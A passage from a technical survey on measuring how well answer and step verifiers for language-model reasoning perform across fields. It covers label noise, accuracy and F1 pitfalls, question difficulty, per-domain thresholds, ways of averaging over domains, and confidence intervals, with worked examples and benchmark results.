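| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 26.3 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 76.0 |

All 24 models scored lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, and the mathematics PRMs dropped the most. The best mathematics PRM trailed Gemini by five points in mathematics and by 26 on LSR-Ben.

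The PRMs mostly failed by missing errors. In biology, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 94.2% of the correct solutions but found the first wrong step in only 20.4% of the flawed ones. The four best PRMs missed an average of 67.2% of knowledge errors, but only 50% to 55% of factual, computational and logical errors. This is consistent with training on mathematics, where most of the information a verifier needs is in the problem and the solution.

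The four best language models missed 26.6% of errors overall, compared with 52.7% for the PRMs, but they more often flagged a correct step before the actual error (28.6% compared with 22.7%). They did worst on computational errors, though results varied widely, with DeepSeek missing 18.9% of these and Kimi K2 missing 54.7%. The main results are for language models with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's score from 50.1 to 58.9, but Gemini's only from 63.8 to 64.4.

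VersaPRM has the best biology score of any PRM, but its training questions also came from MMLU-Pro, and its cut-off for calling a step wrong was tuned separately for each subdomain.

It is harder to say how much of the overall drop comes from the change of domain. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to domain, and the pattern of missed knowledge errors supports this. But LSR-Ben's solutions are also nearly twice as long as ProcessBench's and came from different generators. The comparison between biology and chemistry is cleaner, because their solutions came from the same generators and procedure and are about the same length.

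### Labels from a language model

Human labels at this scale are too expensive for most projects, particularly for training data. For *VersaPRM*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled 84,098 solutions. The model received the question, the correct answer, the solution and definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD steps, and returned the first BAD step if there was one. It found no error in 36,935 solutions and at least one in the other 47,163.

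The BAD label covered steps that were false, irrelevant, dead ends or hard to verify, such as those that depend on an obscure reference. A true statement about a little-known court case might count as BAD under this definition and as correct under LSR-Ben's. Such labels could therefore be harsher in fields that rely on specialist sources.

The developers then compared the labels with their own judgement on 30 questions, taking one solution labelled correct and two labelled incorrect from each. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "incorrect" ones, and estimated that about 75% of the whole dataset was labelled correctly. Because the sample is small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 66% to 93% for the 30 "correct" labels and 58% to 80% for the 60 "incorrect" ones. The sample also averages only about two questions for each of the 14 subjects, too few to show whether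 the labels are worse in law than in physics.

They also tried a simpler prompt, without the step definitions or the correct answer. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the "correct" solutions and from 70% to 62% on the "incorrect" ones. If agreement means only agreeing on whether an error exists, the simpler prompt did worse than a labeller that flagged every solution, which would have scored 17% and 70%. The experiment removed both components at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

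A model's accuracy in labelling solutions may depend on whether it sees the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check 237 physics solutions, both with and without being shown the correct answer. Without it, Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size as VersaPRM's labeller, had a balanced accuracy of 0.595, where 0.5 is chance.

Seeing the correct answer improved the models' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. About a third of the gain came from flagging fewer sound solutions. The rest came from catching more solutions with wrong final answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share flagged fell by eight points among solutions that had a right answer but a reasoning error, although the interval for that change includes zero.

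Mistakes in the answer key can cause mistakes in the step labels. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models flawed solutions and presented each solution's wrong answer as correct, the models flagged the solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. When a false reference answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the model marked a specific step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. This could easily happen by accident, since the team judged 16 of the 99 reference answers it reviewed to be wrong or physically defective.

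Newer models are probably better labellers. In *How2Everything* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83.0% of 200 examples when judging whether a set of instructions had a critical failure. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time. But judging how-to instructions takes less specialist knowledge than judging case law or pharmacology, so this result may not hold in those fields.

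Evaluators can also get labels by planting errors in correct solutions. For MedPRMBench, language models inserted 14 kinds of clinical error, such as a missing safety check or an invented finding, and a program compared the two versions to confirm which steps had changed. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had models write some of the flawed solutions, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them.

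Planting an error makes its location much easier to establish, but as Yeadon and colleagues point out, an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes models make. Comparing domains is risky if the errors are planted in one and natural in another.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The easiest label to collect is whether the final answer matches the key. It is the correct label if the verifier only has to pick right answers, but a poor one for testing whether the verifier can judge reasoning.

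In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. The model uses the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which happens to be the area. For a radius of 3, it would have got $6\pi$ instead of $9\pi$. The team collected responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions, and experts found that 17% of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

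Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning tend to cluster in certain types of question. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes pupils who work out −8 − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule fails on −5 − (−8). Two question types accounted for 71% of such cases in the study, so the rate in a domain may depend heavily on which questions the evaluator chose.

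In multiple-choice fields, flawed reasoning only has to end at the right letter. Suppose a generator reasons soundly, and so answers correctly, on a share $s$ of questions, and that its flawed reasoning reaches the right option with probability $g$. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning behind them is then

$$\frac{(1-s)g}{s+(1-s)g}.$$

With ten options and random guessing, $g$ is 0.1. In an easy domain where $s$ is 0.8, about 2% of right answers rest on flawed reasoning. In a hard domain where $s$ is 0.3, the share is 19%, and with four options it rises to 37%. The real shares are probably higher, because a generator that can correctly rule out a few options is more likely to guess right among the rest. Final-answer labels are therefore noisiest in the subjects where generators do worst, such as law on MMLU-Pro.

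How much this matters depends on what counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues used no multiple-choice questions, and still found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 solutions with right answers. Only two of the 24 undermined the argument for the answer. The rest were side remarks, mistakes that the solution later repaired, or slips too small to affect the result. In medicine even a harmless-looking flaw may be serious. One MedPRMBench solution reaches the right diagnosis, a type of tumour called immature teratoma, after inventing a blood test result. (This error was planted.)

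The choice of label can make a verifier's accuracy differ between domains. In *PRIME*, the answer-matching model CompassVerifier-32B was between 88% and 89% accurate in all four subjects when solutions were labelled on their final answers alone. When the label also required sound reasoning, its accuracy was 67% in mathematics, 74% in chemistry, 77% in physics and 81% in biology. It judged only 4.7% of the solutions with correct answers but flawed derivations correctly, compared with 45.9% for the general model GPT-OSS-120B. These figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary solutions, because the benchmark kept only cases on which GPT-OSS-120B had given inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts.

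### How label noise imitates a domain gap

Suppose a verifier gives a right-or-wrong verdict and its true accuracy is $a$. Suppose also that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that the verifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the labeller's. The verifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A verifier that is 90% accurate appears 86% accurate when 5% of the labels are wrong, and 74% accurate when 20% are wrong. If 5% of the physics labels and 20% of the law labels are wrong, the evaluator will see a 12-point gap and may well conclude that the verifier is worse at law.

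Label noise also multiplies the measured differences between verifiers by $1-2e$, so a real advantage of ten points appears as nine points in the physics set and six in the law set. Noise lowers scores for locating errors slightly more, because a verifier and a labeller that are both wrong will usually name different steps. The second term then nearly disappears, and the 90% verifier scores about 72% with the law labels.

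LSR-Ben gives a weak hint of this effect. Across its nine subdomains, the share of unanimous labels correlates with Gemini's score at 0.46 and with DeepSeek's at 0.61. With only nine points, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Questions that are hard for annotators are also probably hard for models anyway.

The formula fails when the verifier and the labeller make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a verifier that copies a labeller with 80% accuracy has a measured accuracy of 100%. Some shared mistakes are likely if both are language models. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that two frontier models from different vendors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, while the human annotators agreed at only 0.17. No model agreed with a human at a level that would normally count as reliable. Having a second model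 confirm the first one's labels therefore does little to protect against shared mistakes.

### What a hand-checked sample can repair

If specialists check a random sample of labels in each domain, the evaluator can estimate $e$ and reverse the formula:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - e}{1-2e}.$$

If measured accuracy is 74% and 20 of 100 checked labels are wrong, the estimated true accuracy is 90%. But the 95% interval for the label error rate $e$ runs from about 13% to 29%, so the estimate ranges from 83% to above 100%. Checking 400 labels narrows that range to 86–97%.

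A second method doesn't assume that the mistakes are unrelated. The evaluator scores the verifier on the checked sample twice, once with the automatic labels and once with the specialists' labels, and adds the difference to the verifier's score on the full set. If the verifier gets 72 out of 100 with the automatic labels and 87 with the specialists', a score of 74% on the full set is corrected to 89%. The correction has a margin of error of about eight points with 100 checked solutions and about four with 400, so checking 100 per domain is enough to expose a false 12-point gap but not to settle a difference of three or four points.

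The sample should include plenty of solutions with right answers, since automatic labels are most likely to miss errors in these. Checkers should record their own verdict before seeing the automatic one.

It also matters who makes the final decision on a label. Physicians reviewed the labels for MedPRMBench, and a verifier trained on the reviewed labels caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. But Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidates because their corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections were presumably wrong. Others may have fixed errors that a physician could see and the models couldn't, which are the most important cases to include in a medical test.

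## Scoring a verifier when domains differ in difficulty

Even with sound labels in every domain, most scores for a verifier depend partly on how hard the questions were and how often the generator got them right. A verifier can therefore score much better in one domain than in another even though it judges equally well in both.

### Accuracy and the rates behind it

Take a verifier that gives a verdict of right or wrong on each solution. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and it combines two rates. The acceptance rate is the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts (many papers call it recall, or the true positive rate). The rejection rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, also known as the true negative rate. If a share $b$ of the solutions is right, then

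$$\text{accuracy} = b \times \text{acceptance rate} + (1-b) \times \text{rejection rate}.$$

Accuracy mostly reflects the acceptance rate in domains where the generator does well, and the rejection rate where it does badly. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the two rates, so it doesn't depend on $b$.

Two different scores are called F1. The usual one is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the other as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. It counts a flawed solution as a success only if the model identifies the first wrong step, which is harder than rejecting the solution.

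The invented example below compares a useful verifier, which accepts 90% of right solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, with one that accepts everything. (The last row uses plain rejection instead of finding the step.)

| | Useful verifier, 80% of solutions right | Useful verifier, 20% right | Accepts everything, 80% right | Accepts everything, 20% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% | 80% | 20% |
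| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 from precision and recall | 92% | 67% | 89% | 33% |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 85% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The useful verifier's usual F1 score falls by 25 points from the easy domain to the hard one, although the verifier hasn't changed. In the easy domain, F1 also barely distinguishes it from a verifier that accepts everything.

The harmonic mean avoids both problems, but a low value doesn't show which kind of mistake caused it. In the LSR-Ben results from Sun and colleagues, ReasonEval-34B scored 2.9 in inductive reasoning because it passed only 1.5% of the correct solutions. Llemma-MetaMath-7B scored 2.0 in mixed reasoning because it found only 1.0% of the errors. An evaluator should therefore publish both rates next to any combined score.

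### What the two rates show in four sciences

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested reference-based verifiers on 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, chemistry, biology and physics. The model QwQ-32B generated all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed it. A response that derived the right result but then stated a different final answer counted as wrong.

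The table covers the setting where the verifier sees the full response and can write up to about 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy, acceptance rate and rejection rate, in percent. The paper doesn't report the rejection rates or the shares of right answers, but they can be calculated from its percentages, which fit only certain whole numbers of answers (in physics, for example, 876 right out of 997).

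| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 36 | 34 | 45 | 88 |
| xVerify-8B-I (trained verifier) | 81.6 / 55.8 / 96 | 96.3 / 96.5 / 96 | 89.2 / 91.1 / 88 | 92.6 / 92.7 / 92 |
| general-verify (trained verifier) | 68.8 / 88.1 / 58 | 75.1 / 88.6 / 68 | 73.1 / 85.7 / 63 | 94.3 / 97.7 / 70 |
| Qwen3-14B (general model) | 85.4 / 80.1 / 88 | 92.6 / 95.9 / 91 | 84.3 / 92.9 / 77 | 97.0 / 98.5 / 86 |
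| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (general model) | 64.7 / 74.6 / 59 | 75.4 / 85.4 / 70 | 74.8 / 77.7 / 72 | 91.8 / 97.0 / 54 |

In physics, a verifier that accepted every answer would be 88% accurate. The DeepSeek model was 91.8% accurate, only about four points better, and it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Its accuracy was 16 points higher in physics than in chemistry, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 75% compared with 78%.

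xVerify-8B-I has a respectable accuracy of 81.6% in mathematics, but it rejected 44% of the correct answers. If it were used to provide rewards in training, it would penalize almost half of the generator's correct answers.

The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that trained verifiers are more accurate but too strict, while general models accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. The xVerify models are strict mainly in mathematics, and general-verify, also a trained verifier, is lenient. The most accurate model overall in this setting was Qwen3-14B, a general model, at 91.1%, just ahead of xVerify-9B-C at 90.9%.

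Some of the published figures appear inconsistent. The percentages for biology fit 249 answers, although the paper describes about 1,000 per subject. The acceptance rates of two xVerify models are swapped between the two results tables, so one table is probably misprinted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a physics accuracy of 86.7% with both a short and a long output limit, but its acceptance rate is 98.2% with the short limit and 86.6% with the long one. Those figures imply that it rejected 3% of the wrong answers with the short limit and 87% with the long one. This model gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, so the limit should hardly matter, and another misprint is more likely than such a large change.

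Li and colleagues also compared giving the verifier only the extracted final answer with giving it the whole response. With output limited to eight tokens, using the whole response raised xVerify-9B-C's overall accuracy from 89.1% to 91.0%. Accuracy rose by two points in physics and, judging from the overall figures, by about four in mathematics, but didn't improve in chemistry. In contrast, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, with the longer output limit, accepted 94.0% of right answers when given the extracted answer and only 86.4% when given the whole response. Long responses often include abandoned attempts, which may explain the drop. An evaluator has to use the same input format in every domain, ideally the one the verifier will get in use.

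The output limit matters just as much. Models that reason before answering, including Qwen3-14B, gave no valid verdicts when limited to eight tokens, so their scores in that setting would reflect only the limit.

Another benchmark named *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also tests reference-based verifiers, but it divides its questions by answer type: numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and text. Its main set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so a verifier that accepts every response scores 50%. VerifierBench, from the CompassVerifier paper, is a third test set.

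Yan and colleagues' harder set has 291 right responses and 709 wrong ones, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Qwen3-8B scored exactly that, and 12 of the 29 systems scored lower. They built the set from responses on which five language models had split three to two. This puts those five at a disadvantage, because at most three of them can be right on any item, so their average at selection was no higher than 60%.

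### Measuring how well scores rank solutions

Many verifiers output a score instead of a verdict. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well these scores separate right solutions from wrong ones. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and the share of right solutions doesn't affect it directly.

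AUROC can mislead when the evaluator pools many questions. Suppose a verifier scores ten candidate answers to an easy question at 0.9 each and ten to a hard question at 0.1 each. Nine of the easy question's candidates are right, but only one of the hard question's is. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most of the right candidates belong to the easy question and most of the wrong ones to the hard question. But within each question all the scores are equal, so the verifier doesn't help in choosing an answer.

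*UniScale* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.81 for 105,840 samples, drawn from 210 questions and 168 system configurations, and treats it as evidence that the scores are useful for selection. The scores may be useful, but the verifier could reach the same AUROC partly by giving higher scores to easy questions or strong configurations. Pooling across domains adds another cue, since a verifier could give all mathematics solutions high scores and all law solutions low ones. Calculating AUROC within each question that has both right and wrong candidates, then averaging the results, fixes this.

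Even this version is only a rough guide to Best-of-N, which depends entirely on the top candidate. If a question has five right and five wrong candidates, and one wrong candidate scores above all the right ones while the other four score below them, AUROC is 0.8 but Best-of-N returns a wrong answer.

### How difficulty changes the error rates

Balanced accuracy and AUROC correct for the share of solutions that are right, but not for how hard the solutions are to judge. The problems in ProcessBench are all mathematics, but they range from grade-school (GSM8K) to Olympiad level (Omni-MATH). *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reproduces scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B of 82.4 on the easiest set and 66.3 on the hardest. If the two sets had come from different subjects, an evaluator might have mistaken the 16-point gap for a weakness of the verifier in one subject.

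Difficulty doesn't affect all verifiers equally. Between the easier GSM8K problems and the harder Omni-MATH ones, o1-mini falls from 93.2 to 82.4 and Llama-3.3-70B from 82.9 to 43.0, so the gap between them grows from ten points to 39. Some of the decline may come from the labels and the length of the solutions. The first three annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, and flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH.

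*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of difficulty. It used 15 language models, each as both a generator and a reference-free generative verifier. Every model answered each of 4,444 questions 64 times. The questions included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 from all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and 901 in natural-language reasoning. The study measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 generators. The verifiers judged eight responses to each question from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible.

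In all three areas, the acceptance rate for right answers rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the questions to the easiest, while the rejection rate showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the response, so a verifier that gets a hard question wrong will reject a right answer. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the checks where it wrongly rejected a right answer to a hard question, which leaves more than half of those rejections unexplained.

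Errors by stronger generators were harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. To keep question difficulty from skewing the comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, and counted one wrong response per generator for each question. The weaker generators' solutions more often contained contradictions or basic mistakes, which are easier to spot. Two verifiers with extended reasoning showed the same decline, but unlike the other verifiers, they rejected a larger share of wrong solutions when the questions were easier.

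The two effects can offset each other when an evaluator compares domains. Suppose a generator is strong in mathematics and weak in law. The verifier will probably accept fewer correct answers in law because the questions are harder, but it may reject more wrong ones because the errors are cruder. Its balanced accuracy could then be the same in both fields for different reasons. This extrapolates from Zhou and colleagues, who varied the generator rather than the subject in which one generator was weak.

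Difficulty also affects how well a domain's scores separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. On questions of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying answers, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics questions, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even for the more capable models. If a test's law questions are all very hard, a good verifier and a mediocre one may get similar scores on them.

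The number of answer options has an effect of its own. Suppose a verifier solves each question itself, is right with probability $s$, and accepts only responses that match its answer. If all mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then with $k$ options

$$\text{acceptance rate} = s, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = s + (1-s)\frac{k-2}{k-1}.$$

With $s = 0.3$, balanced accuracy is 0.61 for ten options and 0.48 for three. The second figure is worse than chance, even though the verifier is equally good at solving the questions in both cases. Zhou and colleagues saw balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions with few options and explained it the same way.

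### Gain over majority voting and headroom

For selection tasks, the most direct score is the verifier's gain over majority voting, in percentage points. But the gain depends heavily on the generator, which is a reason Zheng and colleagues give for testing error detection directly in ProcessBench.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the responses of two generators on 181 fairly easy mathematics questions, then compared the accuracy of the remaining responses with that of a randomly chosen response, rather than with majority voting. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of Gemma2-9B before filtering and only 2.5 points ahead afterwards. The same verifier thus raised the weaker generator's accuracy by almost eight points more than the stronger one's.

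Headroom also limits the gain, so the natural correction is to divide one by the other:

$$\text{share of headroom captured} = \frac{\text{verifier accuracy} - \text{majority-vote accuracy}}{\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{majority-vote accuracy}}.$$

Here "verifier accuracy" means the accuracy of the answers selected with the verifier's help. In a hypothetical example, a verifier raises accuracy from 60% to 66% in law, where oracle accuracy is 90%, and from 90% to 92% in mathematics, where oracle accuracy is 95%. The gain is three times as large in law, but the verifier achieves only 20% of the possible gain there, compared with 40% in mathematics.

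The same applies to the mathematics PRM in the VersaPRM paper, which gained far more in mathematics than in law. Whether this means it was also better at judging mathematics depends partly on how much room for improvement each subject had.

This correction has a serious flaw on multiple-choice tests, because guessing inflates oracle accuracy. With ten options, 16 random guesses include the right one with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81.5%, and with four options the probability is 99%. A generator that knows no law would therefore seem to leave a lot of headroom in law. To capture it, a verifier would have to work out the answers almost from scratch, since the candidates contain no useful reasoning. A mathematics test with open-ended answers has much less of this false headroom, because random guesses at a number are rarely right.

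The number of candidates, N, matters for the same reason. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a larger N raises the chance that at least one candidate is right. A verifier whose gain stays constant will therefore capture a smaller share of the headroom at N = 64 than at N = 16, so evaluators should compare domains only at the same N.

A partial fix is to count a question towards the ceiling only if several candidates are right. Requiring at least four out of 16 reduces the guesser's ceiling on ten-option questions from 81.5% to about 7%. But the stricter rule also drops questions on which the generator reasoned its way to the right answer only once or twice, and finding such rare answers is one of the main reasons to use a verifier. Reporting both ceilings would be sensible.

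The share also becomes unstable when headroom is small. With 150 questions, five points of headroom is only seven or eight questions, so a single question changes the share by 13 points. Reports should therefore give the raw gain, majority-vote accuracy and oracle accuracy alongside the share.

### One threshold or one per domain

Best-of-N needs no threshold because it only compares candidates for the same question. A verifier needs one when it must accept or reject a solution, or decide which step is wrong. But the same score can mean different things in different fields. Suppose a verifier scores correct mathematics solutions at about 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.6, but correct law solutions at 0.5 and wrong ones at 0.2. Each field has a threshold that separates correct from wrong perfectly, but no single threshold works for both, since one of 0.7 would suit mathematics but reject every law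 solution.

Scoring with a global threshold shows how well the verifier would work for someone who uses it as supplied, without labelled examples from each domain or without knowing which domain a question belongs to. Scoring with a threshold tuned for each domain shows how well the verifier's scores could separate right answers from wrong ones if the user had labelled examples to tune on. If a verifier does badly in law with the global threshold but well with a tuned one, the easy fix is to adjust the threshold. If it does badly with both, it probably needs better training.

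Sun and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each subdomain of LSR-Ben. In each subdomain, they set aside 40 labelled solutions, 20 correct and 20 flawed, and chose the threshold with the highest harmonic mean on those. They excluded these solutions from the test, which is essential because the threshold would otherwise be tested on the solutions used to tune it.

Only five of the 13 PRMs went through this procedure, since the others gave right-or-wrong predictions directly. Those five benefited from some local adjustment using labels from every subdomain, while the other PRMs and the language models were scored as supplied.

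Forty solutions is also a small number for tuning, since a rate measured on 20 solutions can easily be off by 20 points. VersaPRM, one of the five, found 32.5% of the first errors in biology and passed 69.7% of the correct solutions, for a score of 44.3. In physics it found 43.1% of the first errors but passed only 24.2% of the correct solutions, for a score of 31.0. The model may be worse at physics, or its 40 physics solutions may have led to a threshold that was too strict. Repeating the tuning with different random sets of 40 would show how much of the difference depends on which solutions were picked.

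For a new domain with no labels, the fairest test is to choose the threshold on other domains and keep it fixed. Choosing it on the whole test set would use labels from the new domain, which the verifier's users won't have.

### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

To find out whether a verifier is worse in law than in mathematics, the evaluator can compare its scores on questions of similar difficulty. The evaluator first estimates each question's base accuracy, the share of the generator's answers that are correct. A separate set of samples is better for this than the candidates the verifier will judge, because otherwise the same sampling noise would affect both the base accuracy and the verifier's score. The evaluator then groups the questions into bands by base accuracy and compares the verifier's scores across domains within each band.

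In this invented example, the verifier is equally good in both fields once difficulty is fixed:

| | Balanced accuracy, easier questions | Balanced accuracy, harder questions | Share of easier questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 85% | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Law | 85% | 65% | 30% | 71% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. Weighting the two bands equally in both fields gives 75% for each. But a law firm whose questions are mostly hard will still get about 71%, so the unadjusted figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to use the verifier in law.

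Base accuracy itself needs a correction for guessing if the domains differ in format. A generator that gets 40% on four-option questions may solve a much smaller share than one that gets 40% on open-ended questions. If a generator guesses at random on every question it can't solve, the share it can solve is $(p - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$, where $p$ is base accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. For $p = 0.4$, this gives 20% with four options and 33% with ten.

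Zhou and colleagues also tried a difficulty measure that needs no labels. They sampled eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy divided by its maximum for eight answers. If four answers are A, two are B and two are C, the result is 0.5. If all eight agree, it is zero. Their findings on acceptance rates held up with this measure. However, it rates a question as easy when the model repeats the same wrong answer, and it can't exceed 0.67 when a question has four options, so base accuracy is the better choice when labels are available.

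Solution length needs similar treatment, since a longer solution gives a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm or pick the wrong step. In LSR-Ben, for example, deductive solutions have more than twice as many steps as mixed-reasoning ones, so a fair comparison of those two subdomains would require bands for length as well as difficulty. Three bands of each make nine groups per domain, so 150 evenly spread questions would leave about 17 per group. A statistical model that estimates the effects of domain, base accuracy and length together uses the data more efficiently, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of those effects.

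Either approach needs questions of similar difficulty in both domains. If nearly all the mathematics questions are easy for the generator and nearly all the law questions are hard, the few that match in difficulty will be unusual for their fields. The evaluator can then add harder mathematics questions or use a weaker generator for mathematics. Harder questions are better when they are available, because a weaker generator makes different kinds of errors, which are easier to catch.

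## Averaging over domains and stating the uncertainty

Readers usually want a single figure as well as a score for each domain, and the way an evaluator combines the domains can decide which verifier wins. In this invented example, two verifiers judge solutions in four domains:

| | Questions | Verifier A | Verifier B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 600 | 90% | 80% | A |
| Law | 150 | 50% | 68% | B |
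| Medicine | 150 | 72% | 70% | A |
| History | 100 | 70% | 68% | A |
| Mean over questions | | 79.3% | 75.5% | A |
| Mean over domains | | 70.5% | 71.5% | B |
| Weights for a clinic (80% medicine, 20% mathematics) | | 75.6% | 72.0% | A |
| Weights for a law firm (60% law, 30% medicine, 10% mathematics) | | 60.6% | 69.8% | B |
| Worst domain | | 50% | 68% | B |
| Average rank (1 is best) | | 1.25 | 1.75 | A |

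The mean over questions gives mathematics 60% of the weight only because the evaluator had 600 mathematics questions. This distortion can be large on real data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 47% from 1,257 coding questions and 84% from 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions gives an overall accuracy of about 78%, but averaging the two domains equally gives about 66%.

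The mean over domains ignores domain size, but it depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. If the evaluator split mathematics into algebra and geometry, with the same scores in each, A's mean would rise to 74.4% and B's to 73.2%, so A would win. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, also notes that averaging treats all tasks alike, regardless of difficulty or field.

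Weighting domains by intended use avoids this arbitrariness if the evaluator knows that use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each subdomain by its practical importance. The weights from the earlier coverage calculation also work here, but a weighted mean can't include cells with no questions, so it should be reported with the coverage figure.

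The worst domain's score matters most when failing badly in one domain would rule a verifier out. But the lowest measured score tends to understate the verifier's true accuracy in that domain, because of chance. If a verifier's true accuracy were 70% in all 14 domains, with 150 questions in each, its lowest measured score would average about 64%.

Average rank ignores the size of each win, so A's two-point leads in medicine and history outweigh B's 18-point lead in law. It also depends on which other verifiers are in the test. Suppose three more verifiers join, all scoring between A and B in law and below both elsewhere. A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.75, so B now wins. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found flips of this kind in 44 of 57 subjects of the MMLU test after adding a single language model. (They averaged ranks for accuracy, speed and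 response length within a subject, rather than ranks across domains.)

When the intended use is known, the weighted mean is the most relevant rule. Otherwise, the mean over domains is a reasonable default, reported alongside the domain scores. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, because each verifier in the table above ranks first under three of the six rules.

Reporting two averages takes little extra work. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) tested a reference-based verifier on four benchmarks with between 978 and 2,817 items each. Adding coded rules to a language model raised average accuracy from 91.29% to 93.05% when the benchmarks were weighted equally, and from 91.15% to 92.95% when they were weighted by size. The two averages are close because accuracy was similar on all four benchmarks.

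A missing result inflates AutoVerifier's published lead over SCI-Verifier-8B. The average for SCI-Verifier-8B omits VerifyBench, the benchmark on which AutoVerifier scored highest. AutoVerifier leads by 3.2 points in the published averages, but by 2.0 points when both systems are averaged over the three benchmarks they share.

### How little 150 questions can settle

If a verifier is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

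$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a verifier picks the right answer to 36% of 145 law questions, about the size of VersaPRM's law set. The margin of error is 7.8 points, so its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be between 28% and 44%. For very small samples, or scores near 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues used, is more reliable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies such intervals by treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The interval covers only the error from that sampling, and doesn't account for wrong labels or for a law test set that has no questions about contracts.

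The average over domains is more precise than any one domain's score. With 14 domains of 150 questions each and accuracy around 70%, the margin of error for the mean is about two points. But that margin applies only to those 14 domains. For a claim about fields outside the test, the sample is just 14 domains, and if their scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the margin grows to about six. Even that assumes that the evaluator drew the domains at random and that they are unrelated, but some fields, such as physics and chemistry, clearly are related.

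### Comparing verifiers on the same questions

To find out which of two verifiers is better, an evaluator should use a paired comparison, running both on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Questions that both verifiers get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so much of the noise from question difficulty cancels out.

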